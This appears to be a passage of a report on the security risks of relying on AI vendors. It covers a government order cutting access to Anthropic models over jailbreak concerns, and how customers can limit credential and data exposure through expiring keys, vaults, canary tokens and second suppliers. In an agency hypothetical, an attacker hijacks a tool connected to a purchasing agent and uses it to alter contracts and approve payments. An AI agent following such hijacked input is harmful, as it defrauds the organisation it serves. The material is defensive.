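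According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about reported ways of jailbreaking the models, not about a theft. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other AI models. If Anthropic is right, it's hard to see why the order covered only Anthropic. The government may have had information it couldn't publish, but it released neither the text of the order nor its reasons.

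According to Just Security, the most likely legal basis for the order was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, since press reports attributed the order to the Secretary of Commerce. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular buyers in China. A jailbreak could fit this power if it let people use the model to develop a biological weapon.

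The order's breadth is harder to justify. The letters to chip companies named particular buyers, whereas this order applied to billions of people, nearly all of whom have no connection with weapons. It is also unclear whether answering a prompt counts as an export, since the customer never receives the model and the Commerce Department had not previously controlled API access. However, American export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so including foreign residents was less novel than it may seem.

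Anthropic would have had difficulty getting a quick court ruling, because the 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies. Some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out, since the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February. Just Security reports this as speculation and argues that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and how a company could resolve it.

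The government withdrew the order on 30 June, so no court had to settle these questions. The next developer to receive such an order will know little more than Anthropic did about whether it is lawful.

### What a customer could claim

A business that had bought a year's access to Fable 5 and built a product around it might sue Anthropic for the interruption. Anthropic would then rely on a general rule of American contract law that excuses a company from doing what a government order prevents. This defence is strong against a foreign customer, because serving that customer would have broken the order.

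Anthropic's argument is weaker against an American company with only American staff. That customer could argue that the order left Anthropic free to serve it, and that Anthropic stopped only because it had never built a way to check nationality. Anthropic would answer that no developer had such a system and that three days after a release was too soon to expect one. That answer was reasonable in June 2026, but it will be less convincing next time because vendors now know that a government can restrict access by nationality.

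Even a customer that won would probably recover little. Anthropic's standard terms exclude lost profits and limit its liability to 12 months' fees. Most API customers pay for what they use, so they would have no wasted fees to reclaim. The most realistic claim is for a refund of money paid in advance.

### Availability and foreign staff

Cloud companies often promise 99.9 percent availability, which allows just under nine hours of interruption a year. The June order lasted 18 days, nearly 50 times as long. Vendors base such promises on machine and software failures, which they can reduce by installing spares. Because the order depended on who the user was rather than where the server was, neither more servers nor a data centre in Frankfurt would have kept Fable 5 running for foreigners.

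A vendor therefore can't credibly promise that a particular model will always be available. It can promise to tell customers within hours that it has received an order, unless the order forbids this, to keep serving everyone the order doesn't cover, and to refund unused prepayments. It can also keep an older model ready. The June order named two models, so a customer that had tested its product on an earlier version of Claude could switch to that version, though a wider order could have covered it too. A second supplier, particularly one outside the same government's control, gives further protection.

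If an order excludes foreigners but the vendor can still serve Americans, the vendor will probably ask its business customers to certify who their users are. An American company with foreign staff would then need to know the nationality of every employee who uses the model, including those who use it unknowingly through another product. If the company has built the model into a service for the public, it may have to ask its own customers their nationality too.

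American export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens, but an order that excludes everyone who isn't a US national might exclude permanent residents too. The text of the June order is secret, so an employer can't use it to work out which staff a similar order would affect.

Employers can also face legal claims for being too cautious. American law generally forbids them to discriminate by citizenship in hiring or firing, unless another law or a government requirement makes it necessary. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle government claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens. A company that stopped hiring foreign engineers because it feared another order could break the law. Controlling access to each model separately is safer, because the company can then switch off one tool for some staff without moving them out of their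 jobs.

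## How a customer should plan for being targeted

A business can't keep an intelligence service out of its AI vendor. It can decide what the vendor receives, and how long that material stays useful to a thief. A plan has five steps:

1. Decide whether a state would want the business itself, or would reach it only through the vendor.
2. List what the vendor holds and what it can touch.
3. Assume that an intruder gets into the vendor, and estimate the damage.
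4. Reduce the damage.
5. Contract for what remains.

No finished official guide covers all of this. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), meant to help organisations manage the security risks of AI systems, was still in development in April, when NIST (2026) reported more than 1,400 comments on the draft. Customers can already use narrower guidance on AI agents and stolen logins.

In this section's illustrative example, a company that makes scheduling software for hospitals and one naval shipyard sends its AI vendor 40,000 prompts a day, mostly from coding agents. For five days, an intruder reads everything the vendor handles.

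### Who would want the company's data

States look for military and industrial designs, information about officials and dissidents, and, in North Korea's case, money. They also look for ways into other organisations, so a business should review its client list as well as its own secrets. A breach in August 2026 shows how much data one supplier can hold, although nobody has publicly linked it to a state. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup*, an intruder probably downloaded a database containing the data of every customer of Beacon, which supplies software to more than 1,000 charities and other organisations.

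A business that no state is targeting can still lose data when a state steals from its AI vendor. People may never read most of that data, but software can try every password in it, so such a business should worry about credentials first. A business that is a target has to assume that someone will read its stolen data. It must also expect attacks on its own laptops and staff, which no arrangement with an AI vendor will prevent.

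The software company is in both positions. Hospital rotas are unlikely to interest an intelligence service, but the shipyard's schedules could reveal when ships will be in dock.

### What the vendor holds and can touch

The list should start with prompts, answers and uploaded files, then add the places where copies collect, such as chat histories, search indexes, logs and backups. The Beacon data probably came from readable backups. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an API key pasted into a chat can spread to logs, the agent's memory, generated code and error messages. Deleting the chat may leave all those copies in place.

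A vendor's access to a customer's systems may matter more than the customer data it holds. An agent with access to the customer's whole file store exposes files that nobody put in a prompt. In interim advice of 20 August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to count API keys, authenticated sessions and permissions to act in other services as part of an agent's "blast radius", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

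The list also has to cover tools that the company never approved. Harmonic Security's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) reports that 17 percent of the sensitive items Harmonic detected went through personal free accounts. Harmonic sells software for monitoring staff's use of AI, but its advice to offer staff a good approved tool before blocking the others is sensible, because people who lose a tool they rely on will often find another.

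A customer remains responsible for some security work whatever it buys. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft prepared with CISA and the NSA, gives an example of dividing responsibility for online software. The provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the system that issues login tokens. The customer manages its applications' secrets, decides who has access and monitors the applications. Both respond to incidents.

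### Estimating the damage

The attacker gets the prompts already stored when the breach begins and those the company sends during it. At 40,000 prompts a day, a five-day breach exposes 1.4 million prompts if the vendor stores text for 30 days (40,000 × 35), and 200,000 if it stores nothing (40,000 × 5). Turning storage off removes six-sevenths of the exposure.

If 2 percent of prompts carry a live credential, the five days alone yield 4,000 such prompts. That rate is high for people typing into a browser. Harmonic Security detected 5,903 credentials in 22.5 million prompts, or about 0.03 percent, and at that rate the five days would yield about 50. Its figures for coding tools imply about 0.4 percent, which would yield about 760. But Harmonic's data doesn't cover agents working outside the browser, which can read configuration files and may resend the same text with every request.

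Keys also repeat, so 4,000 prompts contain fewer than 4,000 different keys. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports pasted credentials in 0.46 percent of 230,935 sessions with a security-testing agent, and one token appeared 1,023 times. In *WildCode Revisited* (2025), 84 chat conversations contained 34 different keys supplied by users. A company can replace the 2 percent figure with its own by scanning a week of its prompts.

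A customer can make a first estimate of the work involved by counting the keys. The 4,000 prompts would contain about 1,600 keys at the ratio in *WildCode Revisited*. If replacing each key takes ten minutes, replacing them all would take about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks for one person, and the thief can use any key that hasn't been replaced yet.

The damage from stolen text is hard to average, because one document can matter more than all the others combined. Managers should pick the ten most sensitive things they sent the vendor last month and work out what a competitor, a criminal or a foreign navy could do with each.

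### Credentials that expire

Stolen keys often keep working for years because nobody cancels them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* retested leaked credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA, the NSA and the NCSC co-wrote, recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done.

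Each day, the software company sends 800 prompts that contain credentials, or about 33 an hour. Assume that each contains a different, newly issued key, and that the thief collects them for five days before trying them all. If the keys never expire, all 4,000 work. If they last a day, about 800 work. If they last an hour, about 33 work, and if they last five minutes, about three do. IETF's *Txn-Tokens* (2024) gives five minutes as an example lifetime for tokens passed between services.

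A thief who tries each key as soon as it arrives could still use all 4,000, though only briefly, and would need to prepare in advance to work that fast. The attacker in the Dragos study tested some keys within hours, by which time most one-hour keys would have expired.

Narrow permissions limit what the surviving keys can do. If nine in ten of the 33 can only read test data, about three could cause serious harm. IDPro's *Token Lifetimes and Security in OAuth 2.0* also recommends binding tokens to the program that requested them. The receiving service then requires proof that the sender holds a separate private key, so a token copied out of a prompt is useless by itself.

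Short-lived keys require the company to run a system that issues new ones all day, and some older software can't use them. Work stops if that system fails, and an intruder who takes it over can issue keys at will. Stolen documents, such as a shipyard schedule, also stay readable after the keys expire.

### Removing secrets before sending

A filter on the company's own machines can scan each prompt and remove anything that looks like a key. It is fairly cheap, but it will sometimes remove harmless text the model needed. It also misses secrets in unfamiliar places. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that existing detectors look for keys written into code, but an agent's secrets can also appear in plain-language instructions or enter the prompt when a program prints them.

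Never giving the model the key is safer. With a vault, the agent only names the service it wants to use, and a separate trusted program adds the key after the request leaves the agent. Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's vault with 16 checks, and the agent couldn't find the key or send it to the wrong service in any of them. They acknowledge that this is a small test by the product's maker. They also estimate that the vault hardly reduces the danger from keys with excessive permissions, because an agent can still delete a database with a key it can't see.

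The table shows how the measures add up in the example, with an invented filter that catches 90 percent of credentials.

| Measures in place | Prompts exposed | Exposed prompts with a credential | Credentials that still work at the end of day five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: 30-day storage, keys that never expire | 1.4 million | 28,000 | Up to 28,000 |
| No storage | 200,000 | 4,000 | Up to 4,000 |
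| No storage; keys expire after an hour | 200,000 | 4,000 | About 33 |
| No storage; one-hour keys; filter | 200,000 | 400 | About 3 |

These measures deal with nearly all the stolen credentials, but the thief still has 200,000 prompts to read.

### Fixing the route and separating sensitive work

A router that picks the cheapest available provider may send a customer's text to a dozen businesses in a month. The customer can usually restrict requests to named providers and switch off automatic substitution, but will then pay more for some requests, and others will fail when the chosen provider is down. The restriction binds only the router, so a provider can still secretly forward requests.

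Using separate vendors keeps a breach at one from exposing everything. If 5 percent of the software company's prompts concern the shipyard, an intruder at its main vendor would collect 10,000 of them in five days. The company could instead send that work to a more carefully chosen vendor, through a separate account with separate keys. If staff and software still sent one shipyard prompt in ten to the main vendor by mistake, the intruder would get about 1,000 in the same period.

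The company then has two contracts to manage and must decide which work is sensitive. A rule based on folders or projects is easier to follow than one that requires employees to judge each prompt. A separate account with the same vendor is cheaper but less secure, because an intruder who controls the vendor's servers may be able to read both accounts.

### What agents may do

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with access to the finance system, email and contract files. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and gains all the agent's permissions. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments, and the records look normal because every action came from a trusted agent.

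Few software companies could follow the advice literally, since a coding agent that never touches important code is of little use to them. They can still follow its reasoning, for example by letting the agent propose changes but not release them, and by letting it contact only a short list of addresses. The NCSC's August advice also recommends a separate identity for each agent and a way to halt its activity immediately. Companies should practise using that halt procedure.

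A person should approve any action that could do serious damage or be hard to reverse, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Approvals slow work down, and people who have to approve hundreds of requests a day will stop reading them, so it's better to require approval only for a few serious actions. None of these limits stops a harmful action that the agent is allowed to take. If a tampered reply leads the agent to propose code with a subtle flaw, someone still has to notice the flaw.

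### Canary tokens

A customer can plant canary tokens in its own prompts, as Dragos did. The software company could use fake keys, with a different set for each vendor. This costs very little. The company must exempt the fake keys from its filter and make sure its own agents don't try them.

A planted key sets off an alarm only if the thief tries it, so this method never detects a thief who only reads the text. If the company plants 20 keys a day and the thief tries one key in a hundred, the chance of an alarm on the first day is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. By the end of the fifth day, with 100 keys planted, it is about 63 percent.

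Planted documents have a similar weakness. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a document designed to send an alert when opened fails if the thief works offline or an AI service strips out its active parts. The paper proposes hiding a mark in the text itself, for example in the spacing, so that an AI service can recognise and block the document if a thief uploads it for analysis. In tests of the version that used invented documents, 97 percent of the marks survived deliberate attempts to remove them. But the method works only if AI vendors agree to look for the marks, so a customer can't adopt it alone.

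### Running a model in-house

Mayoral-Vilches argues that security testers now send so many secrets to a handful of AI companies that a breach at one could do national damage. He says that only a model on the customer's own premises gives them both confidentiality and the benefits of AI. His employer, Alias Robotics, supplies specialised models for this work, so it gains if customers agree. The danger he describes is real, but a customer who runs the model on its own premises also takes on the work of defending it.

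| | Buying from a large vendor | Running an open-weight model in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the text | The vendor and its suppliers | The company's own administrators, and anyone who breaks in |
| Why an attacker would come | The weights and thousands of customers' data | Only what this company has |
| Who fixes flaws in the serving software | The vendor's specialists | The company |
| Model quality | The newest models | Usually some months behind |
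| Loss of access | The vendor or a government can cut it off | The company keeps its copy |

Fixing software flaws is becoming more urgent. NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's cyber security agency, warns that the most advanced models can now find vulnerabilities in software products. The flaw that let an intruder into NEAR AI was in a free program that many companies use to run models themselves. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays. Staff may also be less careful with an internal system. GitGuardian found that companies' internal code repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets.

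Customers need this planning even though a large vendor is usually better defended than they are. Most of what a company sends to a vendor also stays on the company's own network, so using a vendor gives a thief a second place to look for it. NIST's token guidance says that cloud services offer government agencies capabilities they could not reproduce themselves, but also that agencies often can't see enough of those services to deal with new threats.

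If *h* is the yearly chance of a serious breach at home and *v* the chance at the vendor, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *v*).

If a vendor has a 5 percent chance of being breached, a weakly defended company with a 30 percent chance of a breach on its own network faces a total risk of 33.5 percent, so the vendor adds little. A well-defended company with a 5 percent chance of a breach on its own network faces a total of 9.75 percent, nearly double its risk without the vendor. These percentages are invented, but a weakly defended company should probably spend its money on its own network first, while a well-defended one has more reason to worry about its vendor.

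The same calculation is also a reason for most companies not to self-host. The weakly defended company could cut its risk by at most 3.5 percentage points by running its own model, and a badly maintained server could easily add more than that to the risk on its own network. Self-hosting makes most sense for an organisation that already runs a well-guarded network with no outside connection. The software company probably doesn't, so it would do better to buy a carefully chosen service for the shipyard work, or to do that work without AI if the shipyard's rules require it.

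### A tested second supplier

A company that learns of a breach at its AI vendor will want to disconnect the same day. If it has no second supplier, it may stay connected, and in the example each extra day exposes another 40,000 prompts. A second supplier also helps if a government order makes a model unavailable, as one did for 18 days in June 2026.

The software company has to test the second supplier because models respond differently to the same instructions. It could send 1 percent of its traffic, or 400 harmless prompts a day, to the second supplier and compare the answers. Twice a year it could switch everything for a day. This takes staff time, requires a second contract, and gives another company some of its data. The software company should also check what the two suppliers share. One breach could affect both if they rent machines from the same cloud company, and one US government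 order could affect both if they are American.

### A small firm, a bank and a defence supplier

| | Small firm | Bank | Defence supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely harm | Bulk theft of keys; a huge bill from a hijacked account | Theft of money or of clients' data | An intelligence service reads designs and plans |
| Do first | Business accounts with storage off; spending limits; multi-factor login | Vault and expiring keys; separate accounts for client data; canary tokens | Keep restricted designs off ordinary AI services; use approved ones |
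| Agents | Drafts and code that a person checks | No payment without a person's approval | None near restricted work, except on an isolated network |
| Own model | No | Perhaps for a few tasks | Yes, if it already runs an isolated network well |
| Second supplier | One other tool that staff have tried | Full tests on a schedule | One approved under the same rules |

In an open letter to business leaders, the UK government recommends that most businesses get Cyber Essentials, a certificate for protection against the most common attacks, and that large organisations use the NCSC's more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It also asks companies to require Cyber Essentials certification from their suppliers. A small firm gains more from these basics than from any AI-specific measure, and should put off using canary tokens until it has someone to respond to the alerts.

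Banks and defence suppliers have less freedom to choose. EU law requires banks to have exit plans for technology services that support critical functions. American defence contracts generally require an outside cloud service that handles restricted military information to meet FedRAMP's Moderate standard or an equivalent. A small firm that works for a defence company should plan for that work as a defence supplier would, because a state may find it easier to reach the defence company through the small firm.

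### Questions for the vendor

Even with these measures, an intruder could still read 200,000 of the software company's prompts in five days. The contract therefore has to require the vendor to notify the company quickly, give the dates of the breach and list the affected systems, so that the company can work out what it has lost. The company should also keep its own record of which keys and projects it exposed to which vendor, without storing the keys themselves.

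The vendor's answers to the following questions belong in the contract. A useful answer describes something the vendor controls and the customer could check.

| Question | A useful answer | An answer to distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies can read our text, and where are they? | A complete list, with notice of changes | "Trusted partners" |
| What do you keep after answering, including security logs and backups? | Each exception, with a number of days | "We never store your data", with no exceptions |
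| What could someone who controlled your servers read? | "Your prompts, as we process them", and how the vendor would notice | "Everything is encrypted" |
| How far back do your access logs go, and who can alter them? | A period, and storage that the servers' administrators can't change | "We log everything" |
| Which attackers did you design your security to stop? | Named groups, and the ones it may not stop | "Nation-state-grade protection" |
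| When did you last investigate a suspected intrusion? | A date, the cause and what changed, in confidence if necessary | "We have never been breached" |
| How quickly can you cut off our account and cancel its keys? | A time measured in a recent exercise | "Immediately", with no exercise |
| Which protections are off unless we switch them on? | A list, with instructions | "Our defaults are secure" |

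A vendor that admits some weaknesses is often a safer choice than one that reports none, because it has evidently looked for them. In its guidance, NIST asks cloud providers for transparency about their technology and security settings that customers can adjust, and a customer can cite this guidance when asking a vendor for the same.

A bank can insist on answers, but a small firm may get only a link to a web page. The firm can look for answers there and in the standard contract, and where it finds none, assume the worse one. For example, if the vendor doesn't say how long it keeps backups, the firm should assume that a thief could find last year's prompts in them.
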